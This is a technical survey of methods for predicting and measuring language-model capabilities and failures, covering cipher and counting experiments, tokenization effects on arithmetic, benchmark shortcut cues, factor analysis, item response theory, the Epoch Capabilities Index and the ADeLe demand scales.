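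Because the alphabet has 26 letters, shifting by 13 twice returns the original message, so encoding and decoding are the same operation. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of ordinary sentences correctly and encoded only 21 per cent. The first prediction explains this gap, since decoding produces English and encoding produces gibberish, but the difficulty of the procedure cannot. Both models also knew how words are spelled, since they spelled at least 99.8 per cent of 1,000 test words correctly.

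In the most demanding test, McCoy and colleagues predicted which wrong answers the models would give. They replaced one word in each of a set of ordinary sentences with a similar but unlikely one, such as "otters" for "others", then encoded the altered sentences and asked the models to decode them. Both models wrote the likely word more often than the correct one. The researchers suspect that people would make some of the same substitutions.

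Results for improbable questions were less consistent. GPT-4 gave the correct birthdays for 99 per cent of the most frequently mentioned public figures and 23 per cent of the least mentioned, but a model has to memorise birthdays and cannot work them out. In counting tasks, two of four comparisons went slightly against the prediction. A prediction that a question's probability will "sometimes" matter is also hard to refute.

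### After training in reasoning

OpenAI gave its 2024 model o1 additional training in working through problems step by step. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on an early version. The new training might have removed the effects, but o1 probably also had next-word training, which might have preserved them. Because they had reason to expect either result, the follow-up is a weaker test of their theory than the original experiments, but it shows which weaknesses remained.

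The difficulty with rare tasks mostly disappeared with o1. For example, it formed acronyms from first letters 100 per cent of the time and from second letters 99.9 per cent. A difference can be missed when scores are this high, so the researchers made two tasks harder. When all the words to be sorted began with "i", o1 again did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. On shift ciphers with less probable messages, it also did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12.

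The o1 model still had difficulty with improbable answers. On ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable sentences to 92 per cent for the most probable. It also generated more text while reasoning about improbable answers. On acronyms, it was equally accurate on the common and rare versions of the task but needed far more text for the rare one, so a benchmark that measured only accuracy would not have shown the difference.

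Other cipher tests give less direct evidence. In *CipherBank* (2025), a decryption benchmark, models made many errors with names under two of the ciphers. This fits the first prediction, because names are hard to guess from context, but the evidence would be stronger if the benchmark had compared names with ordinary words of the same length. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o, which lacks o1's training in reasoning, got at most 36 per cent of one set of natural-text messages exactly right with a shift of 12.

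### Easy puzzles and long lists

If familiar text pulls a model's answer towards it, a small change to a famous puzzle should cause errors even when it makes the puzzle easier. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, using altered versions of well-known puzzles, 97 in all. One puzzle starts with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour. The altered version has 15 purple chameleons, so each can meet a yellow one, which leaves every chameleon maroon.

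Models did well on the original puzzles and poorly on the easier, altered ones, often reusing steps from the harder solution. To check whether models could solve the easier problems, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of them with a new setting, such as football fans who change teams, and every model did better on these versions. The models therefore had some of the ability they needed, but the familiar wording hindered them, as it may have in altered false-belief stories. Part of the gap could also come from models treating the altered puzzles as misquotations of famous ones.

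Counting has changed less. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 counted more accurately when the total was a common number, and that it might answer 30 when there were 29 letters. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count identical items, such as a row of the letter "a" separated by commas. They defined a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact total more often than not. Every capacity they could locate was 627 items or fewer, and the median was 50. Claude Fable 5, a leading model from 2026, had a capacity of 317.

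In 77 models tested with reasoning on and off, the median change in counting capacity was zero. Dai and Fan suggest that a written note helps little when the items are identical, because the model cannot tell which item the note refers to. They had turned tools off, so the models could not count with a program.

Many of the wrong answers were round numbers, as the first prediction suggests, but others were not. Past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 short in 32 of 47 errors, and there is no reason to think that 337 is a more probable answer than 437. Models were also nearly always right up to their limit and then failed abruptly. For these models, the length of the list better predicts whether an answer will be wrong, while the frequency of numbers mainly helps predict what some of the wrong answers will be.

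### Numbers in chunks

The format in which numbers reach a model suggests another prediction. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 divide long numbers into chunks of three digits, starting from the left. In the sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, the chunks are:

| | Without commas | With commas |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830, 208, 0 | 8, 302, 080 |
| Second number | 352, 945, 6 | 3, 529, 456 |
| Answer | 118, 315, 36 | 11, 831, 536 |

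When the numbers have commas, the last chunk of the answer is the sum of the two chunks above it, but without commas no chunk of the answer matches such a sum. Commas should help if the chunks cause the errors, and make no difference if the models are just bad at adding.

*Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) found that adding commas to numbers of seven to nine digits raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6 to 97.8 per cent, and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9 per cent. Other separators, such as # and $, worked about as well for GPT-3.5, which suggests that commas did not help just because people often write numbers that way. Separators that kept the original chunks did not help, and neither did extra spaces, so the gain probably did not come from the extra computation that longer text gives a model.

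When numbers were written without commas, GPT-3.5's errors were very regular. If the answer had more digits than either number being added, the model was right only 8 per cent of the time. The first three digits were always correct, and in nearly every wrong answer the fourth digit, where the second chunk begins, was wrong. The number of carries made no clear difference.

Misaligned chunks can't be the whole explanation. Without commas, GPT-3.5 still got about 94 per cent of problems right when the answer was as long as the longer of the two numbers. In six of the nine length combinations in that group, the two numbers differed in length, so their chunks did not line up with each other either. The hypothesis correctly predicted that commas would help, but not this pattern.

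Most of the failure still did not come from an inability to add, because accuracy improved when only the grouping of the digits changed. GPT-3.5 could also make this change itself. When examples prompted it to repeat the problem with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when it received the commas. However, the score without commas is the right one for predicting the results of someone who types numbers without them.

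The gap narrowed in a June 2023 version of GPT-4 but widened again in GPT-4 Turbo. Models that read one digit at a time should not have the problem in the same form. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that the Qwen family reads numbers this way. Newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models still use chunks of up to three digits. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested eight leading models and found that they relied heavily on long chains of reasoning to calculate. Such a chain gives a model room to rewrite awkward numbers, so the weakness may now appear as extra computation instead of wrong answers.

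### Answers that the wording gives away

Careless wording in a benchmark can let an incapable model pass. If the word "not" appears mostly in questions whose answer is "false", a system can score well by looking for "not". In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) asked how many benchmarks have this flaw and whether language models exploit it.

For each of 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, they trained simple classifiers to predict the correct answer. Most of the classifiers used only which words and pairs of neighbouring words appeared in a question, and others used measures such as readability. None could reason about law, space or cause and effect, so any success had to come from surface features. Pacchiardi and colleagues measured success with Cohen's kappa:

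κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of correct predictions and Pₑ is the share expected from guessing. On a benchmark with two equally common answers, a classifier that is right 80 per cent of the time has a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6.

Kappa exceeded 0.2, the researchers' threshold for detectable agreement, on 9 of the 19 benchmarks. It was consistently above 0.6 on two, one about corporate lobbying and one about spatial reasoning. High scores on those two are therefore poor evidence of legal or spatial reasoning unless other evidence rules out the shortcut.

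Pacchiardi and colleagues tested whether language models use the shortcut by comparing the accuracy of 44 models on questions that the classifiers got right and those they got wrong. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did somewhat better on the first group, with adjusted *p*-values between 0.05 and 0.1. The researchers call this inconclusive, partly because the questions with helpful wording may also be easier. Models were also about equally accurate on benchmarks with and without strong cues, which is evidence against heavy reliance on these cues.

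A model would also need some way to learn the cues, for example from benchmark questions that had leaked into its training data. Rewriting the questions so that the cues point to wrong answers would be a better test. Earlier researchers did this with a test of arguments on which BERT, an older language model, had learned to rely on the word "not". BERT's accuracy on the rewritten test was poor.

### Predictions from inside the model

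An evaluator can measure how far a model counts without knowing how it counts, but examining its internal states can yield predictions that neither its scores nor its training would suggest. Dai and Fan found that a simple readout could recover the running count from the internal states of six openly available models. Past a model's limit, the early layers still carried a weakened signal of the count, but the last layer's signal fell as the true count rose. The models still had some information about the number but failed to turn it into an answer.

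This suggested an experiment. If a model stores its running count in its internal states for the last few items, replacing those states with ones from another list should make it continue from the other list's total, even though the text has not changed. This predicts a specific wrong number in each case. One model gave exactly the predicted number in 10 of 13 new cases, another in 9 of 20 and a third in 7 of 18. Control edits that should not have changed the count had no effect.

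No one could have predicted those numbers from the next-word account. But the researchers caused these errors themselves, so the experiment is evidence about where the count is stored and doesn't forecast mistakes in ordinary use. Also, shifting the stored count across all the items changed the answer in only three of the six models.

In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained small models to add three-digit numbers. Some models wrote the answer as a single token, and others wrote it one digit at a time, starting with the units. Because training rewards a model only for the next token it writes, the researchers predicted that just before answering, the digit-by-digit models would have computed only the units digit, while the single-token models would have computed all three digits. Measurements of the models' internal states confirmed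 both predictions.

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the format in which a model writes numbers matters much more than the format in which it reads them, though their results are less clear-cut. Among the best training runs, models that wrote whole numbers were right 98.9 per cent of the time if they read single digits, but 85.3 per cent if they read whole numbers. Singh and Strouse also found that GPT-3.5 needed to see commas in the problem, and that using them only in the answer helped less. However, GPT-3.5 had been trained with one way of dividing numbers, while Baeumel and colleagues trained a new model for each combination of reading and writing formats.

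*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) studies whether language models use separate internal pathways for units, tens and hundreds. If a model does, disrupting its tens pathway should make the tens digit wrong and leave the other digits correct. Counting right and wrong answers could not reveal such a pathway, but a pattern of errors like GPT-3.5's in the fourth digit might lead researchers to look for one.

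### New training and new tools

Retraining can undermine predictions based on a model's internal states or on how it was trained. The first kind applies to one set of weights, so researchers have to check it again whenever the weights change. The second can cover models that do not exist yet, as long as developers keep training them in a similar way. But when training combines next-word prediction with extensive reasoning practice, researchers need to specify how much each contributes to performance. Otherwise they can explain any result by attributing improvements to the reasoning practice and remaining weaknesses to next-word prediction.

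Giving a model tools changes the system being tested. McCoy and colleagues suggested that a model able to run Python code might overcome its sensitivity to probability, though they did not test this. A program that shifts letters works equally well for "owl" and "own". But the model may first have to copy the coded message into the program, and it could make errors there because the message is itself an improbable string.

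Dai and Fan had two models copy a list of identical items into a tool call. Both copied it exactly up to a few hundred items and then began to make errors. A program that counted the miscopied list would give the wrong total, even though it counted correctly. If the program could read the original list from a file, the model would not need to copy anything, and its counting capacity would no longer predict the result.

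## Capabilities inferred statistically from many models' scores

Researchers can also look for capabilities without first stating a theory of how a system works or what makes a task hard. They collect many systems' scores on many tests and look for tests that the same systems do well on. If models that do well on one mathematics benchmark usually do well on another, but not especially well on a geography quiz, some property of the models probably affects both mathematics scores. Psychologists have studied people this way since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on very different ones, and proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain this pattern.

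These methods are population-based, unlike the measurement layouts for simulated agents, which used a single agent's results at a time.

### Factor analysis

Factor analysis explains many correlations with a few unobserved properties, called factors. Each benchmark has a loading on each factor, a number for how strongly its scores depend on that factor:

score = loading₁ × factor₁ + loading₂ × factor₂ + … + error

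Software estimates the factors and loadings by looking for values that reproduce the observed correlations. If a single factor accounts for everything two benchmarks have in common, their correlation is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72.

An analysis might include two mathematics benchmarks and two reading benchmarks. If the benchmarks within each pair correlate 0.8 but mathematics and reading correlate only 0.1, the analysis needs two factors. If all four correlate 0.8 with one another, one factor is enough. Researchers name the factors afterwards by looking at which benchmarks load on them.

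Researchers can claim that models have a separate mathematical capability only if mathematics scores correlate more with each other than with scores on other benchmarks. The evidence that capabilities separate in this way is fairly weak. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

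### The Rasch model

Item response theory usually starts from answers to individual questions. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives the probability that a system answers a question correctly as

P(success) = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

where θ is the system's capability and b is the question's difficulty. This is the curve that measurement layouts use. When capability is one unit above difficulty, the probability is 2.72 / 3.72 = 0.73, and at two units above it is 0.88.

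In the Rasch model, however, software estimates both a system's ability (θ) and a question's difficulty (b) from a table of which systems answered which questions correctly, so nobody sets the difficulty in advance. Questions that many systems fail get a high b, and systems that succeed on them get a high θ.

When every system answers the same questions, the Rasch model ranks the systems exactly as their percentage scores would. The model is more useful when the systems have taken different tests. If enough other systems have taken both tests, their results show how much harder one test is than the other, and the scores become comparable.

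Extended versions add one parameter for how sharply a question separates strong systems from weak ones and another for lucky guesses. With four answer options, a system whose ability is one unit above the question's difficulty would succeed with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.73 = 0.80.

### From one factor to four

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis by Ryan Kearns, recounts the early studies of language models. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Their statistical model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, as they had expected with so few language models.

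In 2024, Ilić and Gignac analysed the test scores of 591 models. They tried to sort the tests into categories from a theory of human abilities, but could not get an acceptable fit. Instead, they found a general factor that accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance in scores, and a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. The same year, Ruan and colleagues studied 77 models with principal component analysis, a related technique that finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation. The first component captured about 80 per cent of the variation, and the first three together captured 97 per cent.

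Later studies have differed on the number of factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor that accounted for 75 per cent of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found that two factors best predicted held-out scores in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) selected three factors, and *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) selected four.

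A strong general factor can coexist with smaller patterns, so these results conflict less than they seem to. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found one general factor, but scores on the MMLU and GSM8K benchmarks were more strongly correlated than this factor could explain, probably because both contain mathematics. *AI Cartography* (2026) also found a dominant general factor, related to model size. The benchmarks' names only partly explained the remaining variation in scores.

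The factors do not separate the best models well. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* listed the five highest-scoring models on each of its three factors and calculated which ranks each could plausibly hold. Every listed model could have been first, and many could have been dozens or even hundreds of places lower.

### Why the number moves

Mixing old and new models strengthens the general factor. Suppose that in any one year, models' coding and vision scores are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 5 points. Over three years, the average score on each test rises from 30 to 50 to 70 per cent. Pooling all three years gives a correlation of 0.91 between coding and vision scores, even though a model's coding score doesn't help predict how its vision score compares with those of other models from the same year.

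Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, measured this effect with 19 models and five benchmarks. The first principal component explained 90 per cent of the variance in the raw scores and 77 per cent after Krakauer removed the trend over time. In a separate analysis by period, using four benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92 per cent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 80 per cent for the next six months and 64 per cent after that, when models trained to reason step by step arrived.

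The decline may be real, but the last figure comes from only four models. Scores from four models can produce at most three components, so the first would explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random. Krakauer warns that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

The choice of benchmarks also matters because factor analysis cannot find a capability that none of the tests require. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used only benchmarks created since 2023, and the first component captured just half of the variance. Models scored high on a second component, of borderline statistical significance, if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. Factor analysis of text-only science and mathematics questions would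 probably have missed this component.

The general factor has at least two possible explanations. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. But on an unusual new task, a model with a high general score should do well in the deep world, whereas in the contingent world it will do well only if its developer has trained it on something similar.

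Epoch AI suggests testing this with a benchmark of some unusual skill that has not leaked into training data. But outsiders do not know what the models trained on, so they cannot tell which skills are unusual for them. Epoch AI treats the second component as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's heavy investment in coding did not also make Claude exceptional at mathematics. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* notes that its own second factor may partly reflect how much a model has practised the kind of task in a benchmark.

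### Adding the size of the model

Larger language models generally do better on most tests. Kearns argues that earlier methods treated size as a capability because each left out either size or measurement error. Factor models leave out size, so a factor can simply reflect it. Ruan's group used principal components in scaling laws, formulas that predict performance from a model's scale, but principal component analysis makes no allowance for errors specific to one benchmark, such as those caused by confusing instructions, and so treats them as part of a capability.

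Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two methods. A model's size affects its capabilities, and its capabilities affect its scores, with room for error at both stages:

capability = weight × log(number of parameters) + residual

adjusted score = sum of (loading × capability) + error

Parameters here are the adjustable numbers inside a language model. The adjustment to the scores allows for guessing and for the S-shaped relation between capability and success. After it, 75 per cent on a two-option test is equivalent to 60 per cent on a five-option test, because each is halfway between the score expected from guessing and a perfect score.

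The data came from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that ran until March 2025. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of questions from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the factors explained. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent. The third appeared mostly in the largest models and affected tasks such as tracking shuffled objects.

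Kearns concludes that size created the illusion of a dominant factor, but another result in the thesis makes this doubtful. An analysis that used the adjusted scores but left out size split the variance almost identically, into 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The dominant factor therefore seems to have disappeared because of the S-shaped curve. The three factors that replaced it also remained correlated with size.

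To test prediction, Kearns left out one set of questions at a time and estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18. The weakest 80 per cent of scores on the missing set then served to work out how it depended on those capabilities, and the remaining task was to predict the top 20 per cent. The errors below are mean squared errors on the adjusted scale, so lower is better:

| Method | Average error on the top 20 per cent |
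|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 3.561 |

Capabilities inferred from other tasks predicted performance far better than model size did. The structured model's advantage over principal components is much less certain. The structured model did better on 12 of the 19 sets, but if the methods were equally good, it would do better on at least that many 18 per cent of the time by chance. Kearns reports that the difference in average error was not statistically significant, and about 70 per cent of that difference came from one set, on working out when events happened. All 19 sets were multiple-choice questions from the same benchmark, so the results provide little evidence about other kinds of work.

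### The case against difficulty estimated from failures

Voudouris and colleagues hold that a capability is a disposition. They accept that these methods are useful for comparing systems, but deny that the methods measure capabilities when the only input is performance data.

One criticism of this approach is that a model's estimate can change when other models join the sample, even though the model itself has not changed. This is harmless if adding strong models lowers every estimate by the same amount, because the differences between models remain. It matters more when models have different strengths. Suppose a sample has 80 models specialised in code and 20 in images, each with a 90 per cent chance of answering a question correctly in its own field and a 30 per cent chance in the other. The code question then has an expected success rate of 78 per cent and the image question 42 per cent,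 so the image question counts as much harder. With 20 code models and 80 image models, the order reverses. A new model tested only on image questions would therefore get a higher estimate for the same answers in the first sample than in the second.

*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that estimates of item difficulty from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from large samples of human test-takers.

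Voudouris and colleagues also object that the reasoning is circular, because it defines difficulty by what systems fail on and capability by what predicts success. An evaluator can partly avoid this by estimating difficulties from existing models and then testing a new one. The prediction can then be wrong, because the new model might succeed on the supposedly hard questions and fail the easy ones. But the evaluator still cannot tell from the estimates why a question is hard or how to write another that is equally hard. Estimates are also unavailable for tasks that are too dangerous to run or whose answers nobody can check.

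Two equally difficult questions may require different skills. One might ask for an obscure person's birthday and the other for the solution to a ten-step logic puzzle, and 60 per cent of models might fail each. A search engine would help a model much more with the birthday than with the puzzle. An evaluator who knew only the questions' difficulty could not predict this difference.

The Rasch model also implies that a more capable system has a better chance of answering each question correctly. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) reports that models differ systematically in which questions suit them, and adds a term for how closely each model matches each question. This can describe the data better, but researchers still have to find out what the match consists of.

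### Good predictions and a link to theory

These methods often predict well. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes work on 172 language models and 22 benchmarks in which between 1 and 18 per cent of the questions were enough to estimate a model's full score to within 2 per cent. So few questions are enough because they are chosen to suit the model being tested. Under the Rasch model, the information in an answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. A question that a language model has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly is therefore about five times as informative as one that it has a 95 per cent chance of answering correctly.

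Most of that success is in predicting missing scores on benchmarks that already have results from other models. Predicting answers to new questions is harder. *Beyond Scores* (2026) labelled questions with the specific abilities they required, estimated those abilities in 41 models, and predicted the models' answers to unseen questions better than its baselines. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (2026) addresses the even harder problem of transferring predictions to a different set of tasks.

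Purely statistical methods also spare researchers from writing rubrics and using them to rate thousands of questions. They can reveal patterns nobody thought to look for, such as the one Epoch AI found in Claude, and help to find faulty questions. Truong and colleagues report errors in about 8.8 per cent of the questions in GSM8K, a popular mathematics benchmark, including one where the marking accepted "$7" but not "$7.00".

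Researchers can also tie difficulty to features of the task, as in the linear logistic test model. It replaces each question's separate difficulty with a sum of the effects of its features. For addition, the formula might be

b = −3 + 0.5 × digits + 0.7 × carries

A four-digit sum with two carries then has a difficulty of 0.4, and a model with a capability of 1.4 should get it right 73 per cent of the time. A six-digit sum with three carries has a difficulty of 2.1, so the same model should get it right 33 per cent of the time. This forecast can be made even if no model has attempted that sum.

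Voudouris and colleagues accept this use of item response theory. Their example comes from research on working memory, where people must remember a list while dealing with distracting items. Theory predicts that the task will be harder when the distractors are the list's own items in a different order, so researchers know what makes it hard before anyone takes the test.

Predicting the difficulty of questions answers the objection about unexplained difficulty, but it loses some of the convenience of starting without a theory. Truong and colleagues report that researchers have predicted the difficulty of reading questions for schoolchildren, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and measured values. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for multi-step reasoning, open-ended writing or interactive tasks.

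### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a prominent example of a single scale built from many tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, with funding from Google DeepMind, and the index now combines 41 benchmarks. It works with average scores on whole benchmarks:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

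Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Rasch model, and the slope measures how quickly scores on a benchmark rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The numbers are meaningful only relative to one another.

WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two of the benchmarks, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes. The formula gives these expected scores:

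| ECI | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 170 | 88% | 99% |

Models that score around 170 on the index get nearly the same score on ARC-AGI, even when one is better than another. The index can still compare them because it links ARC-AGI to harder benchmarks.

The 2025 version used 179 models and 38 benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81 per cent of the variation on average, but it had been fitted to those same scores. Ho and colleagues ran a stricter test with data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before AI models usually fail at it. They used about 60 per cent of the models to relate the index to the logarithm of this length, then predicted the lengths for the remaining models. These predictions accounted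 for 85 per cent of the variation, compared with a median of 62 per cent for predictions from single benchmarks with enough data.

This is good evidence that the index generalizes to a measure outside it. However, the models were released over several years, and Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task. The result therefore does not show that the index could predict which of two models released in the same month would manage longer tasks.

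Forecasts of future models are less reliable. A forecast made in September 2024 by extending the trend would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress, because reasoning models arrived. Ho and colleagues also used simulated data to test whether the index could detect a sudden acceleration. It usually detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of simulations without an acceleration.

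Some of the index's prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude's advantage in software had persisted in recent models, while its shortfall in mathematics seemed to be shrinking. To show such differences, Epoch AI publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. It rescales them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they cannot show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at software.

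The index also depends on which benchmarks and models it includes. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. A model's value can shift when Epoch AI adds results for other models, and a highly specialised model can get a low value despite being very good at its speciality. Epoch AI warns that developers can train for particular benchmarks, which would make their models look more capable than they are.

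The software version of the index is therefore more useful than the general one for choosing a model to write software. Neither version can predict which programming tasks a model will fail, because both use only the model's average score on each benchmark.

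## Eighteen general scales: matching what a task demands to what a model can do

To predict which questions a model will get wrong, an evaluator needs to know what each question requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) sets out a method called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". A language model rates every question on 18 scales, and the evaluator estimates the level a tested model can reach on each scale. As with the measurement layouts used for simulated agents, the estimate uses only that model's own results. But the same scales are meant to apply to any text task, so evaluators don't have to design new features for each one.

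### The scales

Each scale has a rubric that describes levels from 0 (the task doesn't require this at all) to 5+ and gives three examples of each level. Eleven scales cover cognitive capabilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and modelling other minds. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences.

The last two scales measure features that make a question harder without requiring a particular capability. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need to answer. Ten simple sums marked as a single question have a higher volume than one sum, but require no more quantitative reasoning. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have already appeared on the internet, in textbooks or in tests. A nineteenth measure, unguessability, is the percentage chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

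Zhou and colleagues made levels comparable across scales by tying them to human populations. A question is at level 3 if a random sample of 1,000 people would contain someone who can answer it at least 95 per cent of the time, but a sample of 100 would not. This means that about 0.3 to 3 per cent of people can answer it that reliably. At each further level, such people are ten times rarer. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind had graded AI systems by the percentage of people they outperform. ADeLe uses human populations only to set the difficulty of tasks, so a model's estimated level does not show how it compares with, say, a chemist.

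The population rule was only a rule of thumb for writing the rubrics, and nobody gave the questions to samples of 1,000 people. As an illustration in their preprint, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) propose that the Sally–Anne test, a standard false-belief story, might be at level 4 for modelling other minds. Most children pass such tests by the age of six, so the population rule would put it at level 1 or below, which suggests that the levels can differ from those the rule implies.

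It is safer to treat the levels as ordered steps of roughly similar size than to treat level 6 as twice as demanding as level 3. Zhou and colleagues also want the second interpretation to hold, meaning that doubling the level halves the logarithm of the odds of success. But on the S-shaped curves they fit, the log odds fall by the same amount at every level.

### Can a language model do the rating?

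GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rated the questions. To check its ratings, five of the authors rated 50 questions on each scale, with three people judging each question. They discussed any differences of two levels or more until they agreed. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random ratings would produce.

An average of 0.86 is compatible with one-level disagreements on about four questions in five, because under the usual formula for this index, two raters who always differed by exactly one level on a six-level scale would score 0.83. The people had agreed with one another slightly less, at 0.83, before their discussions. Some of GPT-4o's errors were much larger than one level. It gave a question about the results of fertilization a 4 for knowledge of applied science, where the people had given it a 0.

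*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, which builds on ADeLe, discusses whether it is circular for a language model to rate the questions used to test language models. It argues that the rating model only applies rubrics that encode human judgement. This defence is reasonable if the rating model's mistakes are unrelated to the tested model's failures. Zhou and colleagues could check this because GPT-4o was both the rating model and a tested model. They found that the correlation between its disagreements with people and its failures averaged −0.06 across the scales, and concluded that the two are mostly unrelated.

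The average is misleading, however, because it combines correlations ranging from −0.35 to 0.38. With about 50 questions per scale, we would expect a correlation beyond 0.28 in either direction by chance on about one of the 18 scales, but five scales had one. On some scales, GPT-4o's rating errors were probably related to what it found hard, though the direction of the relationship varied.

### From ratings to a capability profile

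To estimate how much natural science a model knows, Zhou and colleagues use only the questions whose demand for natural science is at least as high as every other demand. They calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's capability is the level at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. For Llama-3.1-405B, a large Meta model from 2024, this was 4.3, so it should usually succeed on questions at level 3 and fail on more than half of those at level 5.

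Llama got 62 per cent of these 3,785 questions right. Suppose someone made the test harder by repeating each of its 699 level-5 questions 500 times. Almost all the questions would then be level 5, and Llama's accuracy would fall below 40 per cent. But its success rate at each level would not change, and the fit gives equal weight to every level with at least 100 questions, so the estimate would stay at 4.3.

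The estimate stays stable when the mix of levels changes, but it can shift when the questions within a level change. For example, the top level, 5+, has no upper limit, so replacing all its questions with far harder ones that are also rated 5+ would lower the estimate.

Once a model has a profile, an evaluator can compare the profile with the demands of a new task to predict whether the model will succeed and why. In an example from the preprint, a system has four capabilities at levels (1, 2, 4, 2) and faces a task with demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). The system will probably fail because its second capability is at level 2 and the task requires level 4. It should succeed if that capability is raised to 5, or on a version of the task that requires only level 1.

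Turning the comparison into a probability is harder. Zhou and colleagues tried applying the S-shaped function σ to each difference between capability and demand, then taking the geometric mean of the results. In this example, the four values are 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88, and their geometric mean is 0.52, about an even chance of success on a task the system should fail. Multiplying the values, as a measurement layout would, gives 0.07. The first capability also lowers both figures, although the task doesn't require it.

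Averaging over more scales makes a single weakness even harder to see. For example, the geometric mean of 18 values of 0.95 and one of 0.12 is 0.85. Forecasts from the best-ranking version of the formula differed from actual success rates by about 11 percentage points on average. That version's AUROC, which measures how well forecasts rank successes above failures, was 0.757.

The method's best forecasts come from an assessor that doesn't use the capability profile. The assessor is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each sort questions by their demand levels and vote on whether the model will succeed. It learns from the 19 ratings and the model's record of successes and failures, so it can pick up patterns that don't correspond to any capability. The accuracy of its forecasts is therefore only indirect evidence that the profile correctly explains the model's behaviour.

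### What the benchmarks turned out to measure

Zhou and colleagues assembled questions covering 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks, most of them published in 2024. They discarded questions that GPT-4o judged to be wrongly answered, subjective or ambiguous, and later those where two grading models disagreed about whether GPT-4o's answer was right. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek on the remaining 16,108 questions.

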